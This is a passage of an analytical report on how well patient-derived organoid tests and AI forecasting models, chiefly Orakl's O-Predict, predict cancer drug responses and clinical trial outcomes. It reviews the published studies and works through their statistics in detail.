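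Another team, Wang, Pan and colleagues, did a larger blinded study in 2021, which Li and colleagues include in their review. The test had a specificity of 94% but a sensitivity of only 63%. These rates are consistent with it correctly identifying 32 of 34 non-responders and 19 of 30 responders. In the pooled results, by contrast, the test finds nearly all the responders but wrongly predicts a response in a larger share of non-responders. A single correction for all laboratories would therefore be wrong for many of them.

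The most recent study, *Functional Precision Medicine Using MicroOrganoSpheres for Treatment Response Prediction* (Gobits, Schleußner and colleagues, 2026), used organoids in tiny gel droplets. The researchers tested 37 tumours from 21 patients and reported an accuracy of 83%, a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 85%. Many of the researchers work for Xilis, the company that developed the method.

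Surgeons had removed these tumours after the patients' chemotherapy, so the cells had already survived the drugs. The team was therefore testing whether organoids reflect a past response, which is easier than predicting a future one because a tumour that has just resisted a drug is likely to resist it again in the laboratory. The accuracy was 100% for the 10 primary tumours and 76% for the 27 metastases (tumours that had spread elsewhere). After the researchers accounted for some patients having contributed several tumours, the link between test and outcome was no longer statistically significant for the metastases. Patients with more sensitive organoids went longer without their cancer returning (a median of 8.4 months, against 4.2), but this could also have been chance.

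Gobits and colleagues had several tumours from 10 of the patients, so they could check whether it mattered which one they sampled. For seven patients, the results from every sample matched what happened to the patient. For one, none did, and for the other two it depended on the sample. Such differences between samples may explain some of the errors in other studies. Tan and colleagues looked at the five patients who had benefited despite a resistant result, and found that two of the results were close to the cutoff. In the other three, the organoids were clearly resistant, and the team suspected that the biopsy had missed more sensitive parts of the cancer.

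### Treatments the test failed to predict

The same test can work for one drug and fail for another. In the TUMOROID study (Ooft and colleagues, 2019), organoids correctly classified 11 of 12 colorectal cancer patients who took irinotecan with fluorouracil, as Wensink and colleagues report. For oxaliplatin with fluorouracil, none of the measures reliably distinguished responders from non-responders. Given one organoid from each group, they ranked the pair correctly between 55% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With only 10 patients, that difference was well within the margin of error.

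A study of colorectal cancer that had spread to the lining of the abdomen also found no difference between the organoids of patients who responded to oxaliplatin-based treatment and those who didn't. A third study, of seven patients with rectal cancer, did find a strong link with progression-free survival.

Reviewers have offered several explanations. *Patient-Derived Cancer Organoids as Predictors of Treatment Response* suggests that oxaliplatin may depend more on the immune cells and connective tissue that organoids lack. Wensink and colleagues note that the liquid laboratories dissolve the drug in can affect its activity. Smabers and colleagues found that the antioxidant in the growth medium made tumours look resistant to oxaliplatin, so it could be another cause.

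Better methods should fix the problem if it is mainly technical, and a larger study suggests that they can. *Patient-derived organoids predict treatment response in metastatic colorectal cancer* (2025) is an interim analysis of the OPTIC study, which followed the work by Smabers and colleagues. The researchers enrolled 232 patients and took biopsies before a new treatment began, which tests prediction more fairly than using tissue taken after treatment. They had screened 42 organoids by then. For fluorouracil with oxaliplatin, the positive predictive value was 0.78 and the negative predictive value was 0.80, so about one in five predictions of either kind was wrong. Patients with more sensitive organoids also had longer PFS and lived longer.

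The OPTIC analysis also measured how closely the organoid results tracked changes in patients' tumour size. For all treatments combined, the correlation was between 0.54 and 0.60, so the test accounted for about a third of the variation between patients. That may be enough to separate promising cases from unpromising ones in a group, but not to predict with confidence how much one patient's tumour will shrink.

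Lab tests for immunotherapy have had mixed results too. Wensink and colleagues describe a study in which researchers grew colorectal organoids with immune cells to predict the response to two immunotherapy drugs. The test correctly identified all six non-responders but missed three of the six responders. In a small melanoma study with a similar approach, six of seven test results matched the patients' responses.

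### Organoids compared with tumours grown in mice

*Comparative analysis of patient-derived organoids and patient-derived xenografts as avatar models* (Romero, Magrill and colleagues, 2025) compares organoids with the older method of growing patients' tumours in mice. It covers 411 cases, from 73 publications up to December 2022, in which a patient and a matching model had received the same drugs. The model was a mouse in 267 cases and an organoid in 144.

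| | Mice | Organoids |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with patient | 71% | 69% |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 85% |
| Specificity | 58% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value | 84% | 89% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Organoids are cheaper and faster than mice and spare animals, so performing about as well is a good result for them. But the mouse and organoid results mostly came from different patients in different studies, so this was not a direct comparison. In the cases with better reporting, sensitivity was 95% for mice and 73% for organoids. In the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers say that organoids perform similarly "in some contexts" and call for more prospective studies.

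The positive predictive values differ mainly because 46% of patients in the mouse group responded to treatment, compared with 33% in the organoid group. The lower response rate also makes the organoids' 69% agreement less impressive, because predicting that no patient would respond would have been right 67% of the time. The organoids were still informative, since 85% of responders had sensitive organoids compared with 40% of non-responders, but they produced many false positives.

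The specificity of 60% is much lower than Li and colleagues' 79%. Romero and colleagues counted only patients whose tumours shrank as responders, so a sensitive organoid from a patient with stable disease counted as a false positive. They also included single cases, while Li and colleagues left out studies with fewer than five patients and covered more recent work. It is hard to say which figure is more accurate, and the choice greatly affects a forecast. At 60% specificity, about 45% of organoids would test sensitive to a drug that only 10% of patients respond to.

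### Whether the test improves treatment

A test can predict responses accurately without helping anyone. If no available drug works for a patient, correctly predicting that they will all fail leaves the patient no better off. To find out whether organoids improve care, researchers have to use the test results to choose treatments and see whether patients do better.

In *Precision medicine applied to metastatic colorectal cancer using tumor-derived organoids*, Jensen, Rogatto and colleagues (2023) enrolled 90 patients whose colorectal cancer had progressed despite standard treatment. They got organoid results for 44 of them and offered each of these patients the drug or combination that looked most active, if the doctor thought it safe. Three patients died and seven became too ill before treatment could begin, which left 34. Two months after starting treatment, 17 of the 34 (50%) were alive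 and their cancer had not progressed.

The team based its target on the placebo groups of earlier trials, where about 20% of patients were alive without progression at the first scan. The result was well above that, but the trial had a single arm, so there was no group of similar patients whose doctors chose drugs without the test.

The comparison with placebo therefore can't separate the effect of choosing the right drug from the effect of giving any active drug. Half of the patients might have reached two months on whatever their doctors would have picked. Patients also waited a median of 51 days from enrolment to treatment, and those with the fastest-growing cancers were the most likely to drop out, which would make the results look better than they should. On the other hand, organoids may grow more easily from aggressive tumours, as the PASS-01 team found in pancreatic cancer, which would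 make the results look worse.

No patient's tumours shrank enough to count as a response, and median progression-free survival was 67 days, barely past the two-month mark. Some of the patients whose cancer hadn't progressed may simply have had slow-growing cancers.

A randomised trial would settle most of this. Researchers would test every patient's organoids, then randomly assign half of the patients to a drug chosen using the test results and half to their doctor's choice. Tan and colleagues call for a trial that compares the two approaches. Li and colleagues found 97 trials involving organoid tests that had been registered up to June 2026, but most were observational and still under way.

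Orakl's customers don't need organoids to improve individual care. A test that is wrong about many patients could still forecast a trial reasonably well if its errors cancelled out or were predictable enough to correct. But a randomised trial would show whether the test can detect differences between drugs, rather than just identify patients who are likely to do well on any of them. Forecasting the difference between a trial's arms depends on the same ability.

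### How far the results apply to new drugs

Most of this evidence concerns drugs that doctors have used for years. In Romero and colleagues' collection, 67% of the organoid cases involved chemotherapy alone. Chemotherapy usually kills dividing cells directly, and a dish of cancer cells shows that kind of effect best. Researchers also have the doses and response rates to calibrate the test for these drugs.

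Some studies set the cutoff on the same patients they used to measure accuracy. Gobits and colleagues chose the cutoff that best balanced sensitivity and specificity in their 37 tumours, and the TUMOROID team also fitted its cutoffs to its patients. In a small sample, this can make even a useless test look good. Suppose three of six patients respond and the test ranks their organoids at random. If the researchers decide beforehand to predict a response for the three patients with the most sensitive organoids, they have a 5% chance of getting at least five of the six patients right. If they choose the cutoff after seeing the outcomes, the chance is 30%. Samples this small are common. In the 17 studies that Wensink and colleagues reviewed, the median number of patients with both an organoid result and a clinical outcome was seven.

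The criteria for a match can be just as loose. Wensink and colleagues and the other 2021 review, *Patient-Derived Cancer Organoids as Predictors of Treatment Response*, both discuss a gastric cancer study that compared organoids with patients in only two cases. Wensink and colleagues count both cases as matches, while the other review counts one.

Disappointing results may also be less likely to be published. *Systematic review: predictive value of organoids in colorectal cancer* used accuracy figures from seven studies. The reviewers believed that researchers on four more studies had the necessary data but hadn't disclosed it. They wrote to those researchers, but none replied. Wensink and colleagues warn that their pooled figures, 81% sensitivity and 74% specificity, are probably too high for similar reasons.

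There is much less evidence on experimental drugs, and one of the few direct tests went badly. In 2021 Ooft and colleagues treated six colorectal cancer patients with vistusertib or capivasertib, two drugs that block growth signals inside cells, because the patients' organoids had been sensitive to them. None of the six responded, although two had stable disease for a while. Jensen and colleagues argue that tumours rarely shrink at such a late stage and that PFS would have been a fairer measure. The sample was also very small. If a sensitive organoid meant a one-in-three chance of a response, all six patients would still fail to respond about 9% of the time. But the drugs Orakl's customers will want to test are much more like these two, which are targeted and have little record in patients, than like fluorouracil.

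## Turning lab results and patient records into a trial forecast

An organoid test gives one result for one tumour and one drug. Orakl's customers want the response rate and median PFS for a group of patients, and these depend on the patients as well as their tumours. The same drug can produce a long median PFS in fit, newly diagnosed patients and a short one in patients who have already had three other treatments.

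### The steps in O-Predict

*Orakl takes on four Sanofi cancer assets*, in European Biotechnology, first describes O-Predict's prognosis score, an estimate of how well a patient is likely to do. The score depends on performance status (a doctor's rating of how well the patient copes with daily life), the tumour's molecular profile and the patient's previous treatments.

Orakl combines the score with drug-response data from its colorectal and pancreatic organoids. It then matches organoids to the kind of patients the trial will enrol to form the virtual cohort. Finally, it predicts PFS and the response rate for each arm, so the customer can see the expected difference between the new treatment and the standard one.

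Orakl's patient records follow patients over time, and Pennic says the company also profiles each tumour at several molecular levels. Digital Watch's *Orakl Oncology aims to transform cancer drug development* reports that the data include 40 variables per patient and that Orakl's datasets are smaller than those of some competitors. When the model identifies something new, such as a possible biomarker, Orakl tests it on its organoids and feeds the result back into the model.

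The published outline leaves out most of what an outsider would need to reproduce a forecast. The biggest gap is the formula that converts a lab result into months of PFS. Also missing are the weights in the prognosis score, the rule for deciding that an organoid resembles a trial patient, the number of organoids in a typical virtual cohort, the margin of error on a forecast, and how Orakl chooses doses for a drug that has barely entered trials. Customers paying for a forecast should ask for all of these.

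### What patient records add

The best public evidence on why Orakl needs patient records is a study it presented at a 2024 congress of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO). The company's scientists and their colleagues had collected 155 organoids, 85 from colorectal cancers and 70 from pancreatic cancers. They tested each one with the drugs the patient received after the laboratory had established the organoid.

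The researchers could compare the prediction with the tumour's actual response for 56 patients. Sensitivity was 83%, specificity was 88% and the AUROC was 90.3%. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen responder a better score than a randomly chosen non-responder, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect.

The 90.3% AUROC describes how well the 2024 model ranked individual patients, whereas the 90% accuracy that Orakl's investor Norrsken now cites is about forecasting trials. European Biotechnology traces the later figure to a 2026 preprint. The 2024 model's overall accuracy for individual patients must have been between 83% and 88%, because overall accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of responders and non-responders.

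Predicting PFS was much harder. For this the team used a Cox model, the standard tool for studying how long patients go before an event such as progression or death:

rate of progression or death = baseline rate × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are facts about a patient, such as the organoid result or the number of previous treatments. The b's are weights estimated from the data. Raising a variable by one unit multiplies the rate by exp(b), which is the hazard ratio for that variable. The model assumes that this ratio stays the same over time, but the baseline rate can rise or fall in any pattern.

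| | Organoid result alone | With clinical and molecular variables |
|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Hazard ratio for the organoid result | 2.82 | 4.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.25 to 6.33 | 1.66 to 11.41 |

The hazard ratio of 2.82 means that patients with an unfavourable organoid result got worse or died at nearly three times the rate of the others. The C-index is the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order, counting only pairs where the researchers know whose cancer progressed first. They may not know this if one patient left the study early. With the organoid result alone, the model ordered 59% of pairs correctly, only 9 percentage points better than chance.

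A test can have a hazard ratio near 3 and a C-index near 0.5 if it puts both patients in the same group in most pairs, because it can't rank patients within a group. Suppose that a test sorts patients into two groups and a quarter of them get a favourable result, as in Cartry and colleagues' drug panel. With a hazard ratio of 2.82, in a pair with one patient from each group, the patient with the unfavourable result would progress first 74% of the time (2.82 ÷ 3.82). In the 62.5% of pairs where both patients are in the same group, the test would be right half the time. The C-index would then be 0.375 × 0.74 + 0.625 × 0.5, or 0.59.

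Adding the patient's records raised the C-index to 0.69, which is 0.19 above chance. The records let the model rank patients who had the same organoid result. Each additional previous treatment, for instance, multiplied the rate of progression or death by 1.37. By these estimates, a patient with an unfavourable organoid result would have about 8.2 times the rate of a patient with a favourable result and two fewer previous treatments (4.36 × 1.37²).

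The hazard ratio for the organoid result also rose, from 2.82 to 4.36. The researchers think clinical and molecular differences between patients had been hiding part of the test's value. For example, if sensitive organoids came more often from patients with a poor outlook, a simple comparison would make the test look weaker than it was. There is also a purely mathematical reason, which is that adjusting a Cox model for anything that strongly affects survival tends to push the other hazard ratios further from 1. With confidence intervals this wide, the rise could be largely chance.

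The study had only 53 patients with usable PFS data, about a third of the collection. Adding variables to a model almost always improves its fit to the patients used to build it, even if the variables are useless, and the abstract doesn't mention testing the model on separate patients. Some of the gain from 0.59 to 0.69 may therefore disappear in new patients. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable, which would allow around five variables here, far fewer than the 40 that Orakl records.

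The abstract gives cancer type a hazard ratio of 1.89 with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.58. This is probably a misprint, because an estimate cannot lie outside its own interval, and an upper limit of about 4 would fit the other figures. Performance status at diagnosis made no clear difference (a hazard ratio of 0.89, p = 0.69), although O-Predict's prognosis score now includes performance status. That may be reasonable, since a patient's fitness when a treatment starts can be very different from their fitness at diagnosis, and 53 patients are too few to rule out an effect.

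The team also calculated a growth modulation index, which divides the time a patient's cancer stayed under control on one treatment by the time it did on the previous one. Across 73 cases, the index was 1.81 for treatments the organoid test had marked as hits and 0.78 for the rest. Cancers usually progress faster with each new treatment, so an index of 1.81 is impressive. Because each patient serves as their own comparison, the result suggests that the organoids do more than pick out patients who would have done well anyway.

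### Matching organoids to a trial

Suppose that 60% of the patients in an arm resemble past patients with a median PFS of 6 months, and the other 40% resemble past patients with a median of 3 months. To forecast the median for the whole arm, the forecaster has to add up the patients in both groups who are still free of progression at each point in time, then find when the total falls to half the arm. A weighted average of the two medians, 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 months, doesn't give the right answer.

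If survival is exponential, patients progress at a constant rate, so the first group halves every 6 months and the second every 3. The share of the arm still free of progression after t months is:

S(t) = 0.6 × 2^(−t/6) + 0.4 × 2^(−t/3)

At 4.8 months this is 47.7%, so the arm has already passed its median, which is about 4.5 months. The average is too high because it includes the slower group's long times in full, while the median depends only on when half the arm has progressed, and many of those early progressions are in the faster group. Response rates are simpler because the arm's rate is the weighted average of the two groups' rates, which is 22% if 30% of the first group and 10% of the second respond.

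Matching also affects the predicted benefit of a drug. Imagine a new drug that doubles the median of the slower group to 12 months and does nothing for the faster group:

| Patients in each arm | Median without the drug | Median with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 60% slower, 40% faster | 4.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 40% slower, 60% faster | 3.9 months | 4.8 months |

The drug adds about 2 months in one trial and less than 1 in the other, although its effect on any given patient is the same. A forecaster could have perfect laboratory data and still badly misjudge the trial by getting the mix of patients wrong. The trial's entry rules help by limiting who may join, but the mix also depends on which hospitals take part and what other treatments are available there.

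A company can correct an unbalanced collection by giving some organoids more weight, but this makes the forecast less precise. Say it has 70 pancreatic organoids, 14 from the slower group and 56 from the faster one, and wants to forecast the trial with 60% slower patients. The 14 slower-group organoids then get 60% of the weight. The effective sample size is 1 ÷ (0.6² ÷ 14 + 0.4² ÷ 56), or 35, so the collection is as informative as a well-matched one half its size.

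The problem gets worse as trials become more selective. Unlearn's *part 2 from data matching to trial calibrated digital twins in oncology* points out that the number of directly comparable patients falls sharply when a trial targets a narrow population. Published trial results are reliable only for the people who took part, and applying them to a trial with different entry rules requires assumptions that are hard to check. Unlearn sells an alternative to matching, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but simple arithmetic supports the point. If only 5% of patients have the mutation a drug targets, a collection of 155 organoids will contain about eight with that mutation.

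### What machine learning can and can't learn

A Cox model with a few variables can be fitted without special AI. Machine learning becomes more useful when there are thousands of measurements per tumour, such as the activity of every gene, or when the effect of one variable depends on another, such as a mutation that matters only in patients who have already had a certain drug. It could also predict results for drugs and tumours that the lab never tested together, which would save a lot of work.

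The main obstacle is the shortage of organoid data. Most models of drug response are trained on cell lines, which are cancer cells that have grown in laboratories for years, often in flat layers. Cell lines are cheap and easy to test in bulk. In *PDO Drug Screening Data for Evaluating and Training AI Drug Response Prediction*, Zhu, Marlor and colleagues (2026) drew on about 465,000 experiments, each testing one drug on one cell line. Their own four organoid studies supplied fewer than 3,000 pairings of an organoid with a drug, from 57 organoids, mostly colorectal with some head and neck cancers.

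They trained six existing models to predict the area under the dose-response curve from a tumour's gene activity and the drug's chemical structure. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse. On cell lines the models had an average R² of 0.77. On organoids they did far worse, until the team added some organoid data to the training:

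| Organoid dataset | Trained on cell lines only | Organoid data added, familiar tumours | Organoid data added, new tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 organoids) | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 2 (5 organoids) | −0.26 | 0.55 | −1.37 |
| 3 (10 organoids) | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 4 (47 organoids) | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The models had been trained on how each familiar tumour's organoid responded to other drugs. They had no such data for the new tumours, which is closer to the situation with a new patient, and their scores were lower in every dataset. The second dataset is a special case because the laboratory hadn't mixed the culture medium properly and some wells received more cells than others. For the tests on new tumours, the models were also trained on only three of that dataset's organoids at a time.

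These results support Orakl's strategy in one respect, because a small amount of organoid data was more useful than a huge amount of cell-line data. Rivals therefore can't easily match a large organoid collection with public datasets. The type of model mattered much less, and all six models had an R² between 0.54 and 0.61 on new tumours in the largest organoid dataset.

Combining data from different laboratories is harder. Three of the studies tested many of the same drugs on the same organoids and cell lines, but with different protocols, and their results correlated at only 0.37 to 0.65. Even at 0.65, one laboratory's results account for about 42% of the variation in another's. A model can't predict a measurement better than a repeat of that measurement would, so this disagreement limits what Orakl could gain from outside data. It also gives the company a reason to produce new data in its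 own laboratory, as long as it keeps its methods consistent.

Retraining can also make a model less accurate on the data it was first trained on. When Zhu and colleagues further trained a cell-line model on organoids, its predictions for organoids usually improved a little more, but it lost much of its accuracy on cell lines. In one case, R² rose from 0.61 to 0.63 on new organoids but fell from 0.68 to 0.05 on cell lines. A company that updates its model with each new experiment needs to check that the model still works on data from earlier ones.

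The scores may also overstate how well the models would forecast trials. Some drugs kill nearly all cells at high doses and others kill almost none, so a model can get a respectable R² by learning how toxic each drug is on average. Forecasting a response rate requires predicting which tumours respond to the same drug, and a single R² across all drugs doesn't measure that separately. Zhu and colleagues also never held back whole drugs for testing, so the study didn't measure how accurate the models would be for a drug absent from their training data, though they can produce a prediction for any molecule with a known structure.

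A different approach is to measure a few of a tumour's drug responses and predict the rest. *ScreenShot* (de Mathelin, Tosh and Tansey, 2026) describes a model that does this without genetic data about the tumour. The team trained it on about 30 million viability measurements from 40 datasets, covering roughly 3,700 drugs and 6,000 samples. When a laboratory gives it a small set of results for a new tumour, the model uses the patterns it has learned to predict the tumour's response to other drugs, doses and combinations. On four datasets that it hadn't trained on, it beat all the methods the team compared it with.

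ScreenShot can also suggest which experiments to do next. It favours treatments that look likely to work on the tumour but not on the controls, while spreading the tests across different kinds of treatment. The team found as many hits this way as with evenly spread tests, using a third as many experiments. This could help a company with few cells per patient, especially if it has to test a new drug together with several kinds of chemotherapy.

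The model learns about each drug from its effects on cells and ignores its chemistry. That lets it handle antibodies as easily as pills, but it has no information about a drug that wasn't in its training data. For such a drug, it uses a generic placeholder and relies on whatever results the laboratory has supplied, so researchers must first test the drug on living tumour cells.

ScreenShot and the models that Zhu and colleagues tested predict what will happen in a dish, so they cannot forecast a trial. A forecaster would still have to predict patients' outcomes from the lab results. That step depends more on the number of patients with both an organoid and a known outcome than on the number of wells in the laboratory, and the number of such patients grows much more slowly.

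### Forecasts without organoids

Some companies build their forecasts from patient data alone. They often call the result a digital twin, a computer model that stands in for a patient. Howe reserves the term for models that keep updating with the patient's data and also influence decisions, such as which experiment to run or which treatment to give, but many products sold as digital twins are simpler.

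Concr's FarrSight-Twin applies statistical methods from astrophysics to patients' clinical records and tumour genetics to predict how they will respond to chemotherapy. The ASCO Post's *Scientists Develop a ‘Digital Twin’ Model to Predict Cancer Treatment Responses* describes a study that used it to simulate eight finished trials. The trials covered cancers including breast, pancreatic and ovarian, and each had randomly assigned patients to one of two treatments. The team making the forecasts didn't know the results of four of the trials.

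The researchers compared the log odds ratio for response in each simulated trial with that in the real trial. If 40% of patients respond in one arm and 25% in the other, the odds are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75. The first odds are twice the second, so the log odds ratio is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The predictions agreed with the real results in all eight trials. This test is useful because it measures the difference between arms, but it doesn't show that the predicted response rates were right. Response rates of 4% and 2% would give nearly the same log odds ratio as 40% and 25%.

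FarrSight-Twin also predicted overall survival across 23 types of solid tumour with an AUC of 0.78. In a public tumour database, patients who had received the treatment it would have recommended did better than those who hadn't. But their doctors had chosen the treatments, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Concr paid for the study.

*Developing a digital twin framework for colorectal cancer outcome prediction*, from the company ConcertAI, used data from 2,100 people with colorectal cancer, about 40 times as many as Orakl had for PFS in 2024. A neural network compressed each patient's data into a short list of numbers, then used the list to reconstruct the patient's characteristics and predict survival. On patients it hadn't trained on, its C-index for overall survival was 0.60. The ratio of two liver enzymes in a blood test alone had a C-index of 0.57.

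That is a modest result for so much data, but it doesn't prove that Orakl's 0.69 is better. Overall survival and PFS are different outcomes, and ConcertAI set aside a tenth of its patients for testing, whereas Orakl's figure may come from the same patients its model learned from.

ConcertAI also used its model to simulate hypothetical changes. Raising the enzyme ratio from 0.37 to 2.7 cut the predicted median survival from 37 months to 34, each with a margin of 3 months. This shows that the model behaves consistently, but not that a drug that lowered the ratio would add 3 months of life. The ratio may only be a sign of how ill a patient is, in which case changing it would do nothing for the cancer.

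A model can predict which patients will do well without being able to predict which drug will help them. Yesil Science's *AI fails to predict pancreatic cancer drug choice* (2026) describes an AI model that combined several kinds of patient data. The model ranked people with pancreatic cancer by risk better than other biomarkers did, but it failed its main test, which was to match patients with the right drug. Such a model could still be good at forecasting the control arm of a trial, but it would be of little use for forecasting the difference between the arms.

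There is a good case for using patient data alone. It reflects what happens in real patients, including the effects of the immune system, blood supply, side effects and missed doses, most of which a standard organoid leaves out. It includes patients whose tumours would never grow in a laboratory, and it can cover thousands of people. For treatments that doctors already use, it also contains the outcomes the forecaster wants to predict.

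Orakl's advantage is that it can run experiments. Hospital records make it hard to separate a drug's effect from the reasons a doctor chose it, because patients who received a stronger treatment may have been younger or fitter. In a laboratory, scientists can put samples of the same tumour in two wells and add the drug to only one, so any consistent difference between the wells comes from the drug.

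A third approach, between these two, is *ODFormer*, a model that predicts how a tumour would respond to a drug from the tumour's mutations and gene activity. It was trained on about 14,000 tests of 98 drugs on 183 pancreatic organoids, and its predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with standardised laboratory results. Because it doesn't need a new organoid for each patient, it could cover people whose tumours won't grow in the lab. But all its drug-response data came from tumours that did grow, so it may be less accurate for those patients.

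### Drugs that no patient has taken

A model built only on patient records has no outcome data for a drug that has never been given to a patient. It can forecast how the control arm will do, and its makers can guess from similar drugs how patients on the new drug will do. That guess may be quite good for the fifth drug against the same target but poor for the first.

Such a model becomes more useful once a trial has begun. The FarrSight-Twin paper suggests using the model when a trial adds a new drug to standard chemotherapy and has no control arm. The model predicts how each patient would have done on the chemotherapy alone, and the drugmaker compares that prediction with the patient's actual outcome. This could make a small early trial much more informative, but it comes too late for a company that wants a forecast before treating anyone.

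Orakl can test the drug on tumour cells before any patient takes it, and use patient records to predict how the trial's patients would do without it. Howe argues for combining laboratory tests with a computer model in this way, using each to correct the other, and thinks it could help to rank drug candidates and design trials. He regards laboratory models such as organoids as established research tools, but sees the use of fully combined systems in routine patient care as an ambition.

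Orakl still has to convert a laboratory result into a clinical one, and it can learn to do this only from drugs that patients have already taken. Suppose 40% of the organoids in a virtual cohort are sensitive to a new drug, and patients with resistant tumours have a median PFS of 3 months. If the hazard ratio of 4.36 from the ESMO study applies and survival is exponential, the median would be about 13 months for patients with sensitive tumours and 4.9 months for the whole arm. At the ends of the hazard ratio's confidence interval, 1.66 and 11.41, the arm's median would be 3.6 and 6.1 months.

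That range reflects only the uncertainty about older drugs, which comes mostly from having so few patients. A drug that works in a new way could have a different ratio. If such a drug kills organoids but does nothing in patients, the ratio is 1 and the arm's median is 3 months.

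## Testing the forecasts against finished and future trials

A retrospective test of a forecasting model uses trials that already have results. In a prospective test, the forecasters finalize their prediction before the result is known. Most of the public evidence on O-Predict is retrospective and comes from an April 2026 preprint, a paper posted online before journal publication.

In the preprint, the model forecast the results of 23 past trials in colorectal and pancreatic cancer, Stanciuc reports. Its forecasts of progression-free survival were off by an average of 0.82 months, or about 25 days, and it picked the better treatment in seven of eight cases. Most of the trials involved standard chemotherapy. Press accounts don't name the trials or the drugs, and they don't explain what data the model had already been trained on or whether a simpler method would have done as well.

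It is also unclear why 23 trials provided only eight comparisons between treatments. Many of the trials may have had a single arm, or one arm may have included a drug that doesn't work on organoids in a dish, such as bevacizumab. If Orakl chose the eight for another reason, a customer would want to know what it was.

### What "90% accurate" measures

Accounts of the 90% figure differ. The investor Norrsken says the system is 90% accurate but does not specify at what. Pennic says it predicts the outcomes of cancer trials with 90% accuracy, while *AI Cancer Models Face Validation Challenge* (Yesil, 2026) applies the figure to predicting drug responses. European Biotechnology reports "up to 90%", which suggests that 90% was the best of several results.

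None of these accounts defines the 90% figure, and it doesn't follow directly from the published results. It could be seven of eight, or 87.5%, rounded up. It could also come from the relative error, since an error of 0.82 months would be about 10% if the median PFS in the trials averaged about 8 months. Or it could be a correlation between predicted and actual results.

A relative error of 10% does not show whether the model can distinguish a good drug from a bad one. The same 0.82 months would be a 23% error for a trial arm with a median progression-free survival of 3.5 months, which is typical of pancreatic cancer patients on their second treatment.

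If 90% is the share of trials in which the model correctly predicted success or failure, the value of that figure depends on how many of the trials succeeded. By Chancellor's figures, predicting that every cancer drug entering phase 1 will fail to win approval would be right about 95% of the time, but useless. A customer should ask Orakl what it counted as a correct prediction, how many predictions it made, and how often guessing the more common outcome every time would have been right.

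### Seven out of eight

The model picked the better treatment seven times out of eight, which is a good result from a very small test. Coin flips would do at least that well 3.5% of the time, since one of the 256 possible sequences gets all eight right and eight get exactly seven right.

The exact 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from 47%, which is no better than a coin flip, to 99.7%, which is almost perfect.

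A coin flip is also easy to beat, because oncologists already know a lot about standard chemotherapy, for instance that adding a second active drug to a first often lengthens PFS. Suppose that a simple rule, such as always picking the arm with more drugs, is right 75% of the time. It would get at least seven out of eight right in 37% of such tests, so this result couldn't show that O-Predict is better than the rule.

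The result would be weaker still if the company had tried several versions of its model. If ten versions each guessed independently, there would be a 30% chance that at least one got seven or more right. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Orakl did this, but building a model usually involves trying many settings, and developers who already know the outcomes can easily keep the settings that work.

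### What an average error of 0.82 months means

Drugmakers mostly want to know the difference between two arms of a trial, and the forecast for each arm has its own error. If these errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, an average error of 0.82 months, ignoring direction, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.82 ÷ 0.80, or 1.03 months. If the errors in the two arms are also independent, the standard deviation of the error in their difference is √2 times as large, or 1.45 months.

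The chance of ranking the arms correctly depends on how far apart they really are. It also depends on whether the errors tend to go in the same direction. If the forecaster assumes that the patients are healthier than they are, the forecasts for both arms will be too high, and much of the error will cancel out. The table shows the chance of picking the better arm with independent errors and with errors that have a correlation of 0.5:

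| True difference in median PFS | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 63% | 69% |
| 1 month | 75% | 83% |
| 1.8 months | 89% | 96% |
| 3 months | 98% | 99.8% |

If the errors are independent and the arms typically differ by 1.8 months, the model should be right about seven times in eight, so the two published results are consistent with each other. But a model with the same error would do much worse on trials where the arms differ only slightly, which are the trials where a drugmaker most needs help.

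Drugmakers also need to know how large the benefit will be. If the forecast errors are independent, the predicted difference would be off by 1.16 months on average. For a new drug forecast to add 2 months, the 95% range would run from a loss of 0.9 months, which would end most drug programmes, to a gain of 4.9 months, which would be a major advance in pancreatic cancer.

Some of the 0.82 months isn't the model's fault, because a trial's median is only an estimate from a limited number of patients. If PFS is exponential and the researchers follow everyone until their cancer progresses, the standard error of the median is roughly:

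standard error = 1.44 × median ÷ √(number of patients)

For an arm of 100 patients with a true median of 6 months, the standard error of the reported median is 0.87 months. Even a forecast of exactly 6 months would miss the reported median by about 0.69 months on average. With 400 patients, it would miss by about 0.35 months.

How much of the error comes from the model depends on the size of the trials. If they were mostly small, an error of 0.82 months is close to the best anyone could do, and the model's own error would average only about 0.44 months. That would be remarkable, but also a reason to check carefully that the trial results hadn't leaked into the model. If the arms had several hundred patients each, most of the error would come from the model.

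### Comparing the model with a simple guess

The simplest alternative to O-Predict is to use old trial results. To forecast an arm that receives a standard treatment, someone can average the median PFS from earlier trials of the same treatment in similar patients. This costs almost nothing and needs no organoids.

For some arms the guess would be very good. Consultant360's *2026 ASCO Conference Coverage* (2026) reports that existing second-line treatments for advanced pancreatic cancer have a median PFS of 3 to 4 months. If a trial's median PFS fell within that range, a guess of 3.5 months would be wrong by at most half a month, which is less than O-Predict's average error.

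Mixing two cancers in one test can also make a weak method look strong. In a hypothetical test, half of the trials are in colorectal cancer, with medians around 9 months, and half are in pancreatic cancer, with medians around 4 months. Within each cancer, the medians have a standard deviation of 1 month. A forecaster who knew only the type of cancer, and guessed 9 or 4 months, would have an average error of 0.80 months and a correlation of 0.93 with the real results. The medians of real trials probably vary more than this, because some enrol newly diagnosed patients and others enrol patients who have already had several treatments, but anyone can look up that information too.

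A fair way to report the result is as a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's average error ÷ simple guess's average error)

O-Predict's skill would be 0.5 if the simple guess were off by 1.64 months on the same trials, meaning it had halved the error, and zero if the guess were off by 0.82 months. The guess must use only trials that had reported before the one being forecast, or it would have an unfair advantage.

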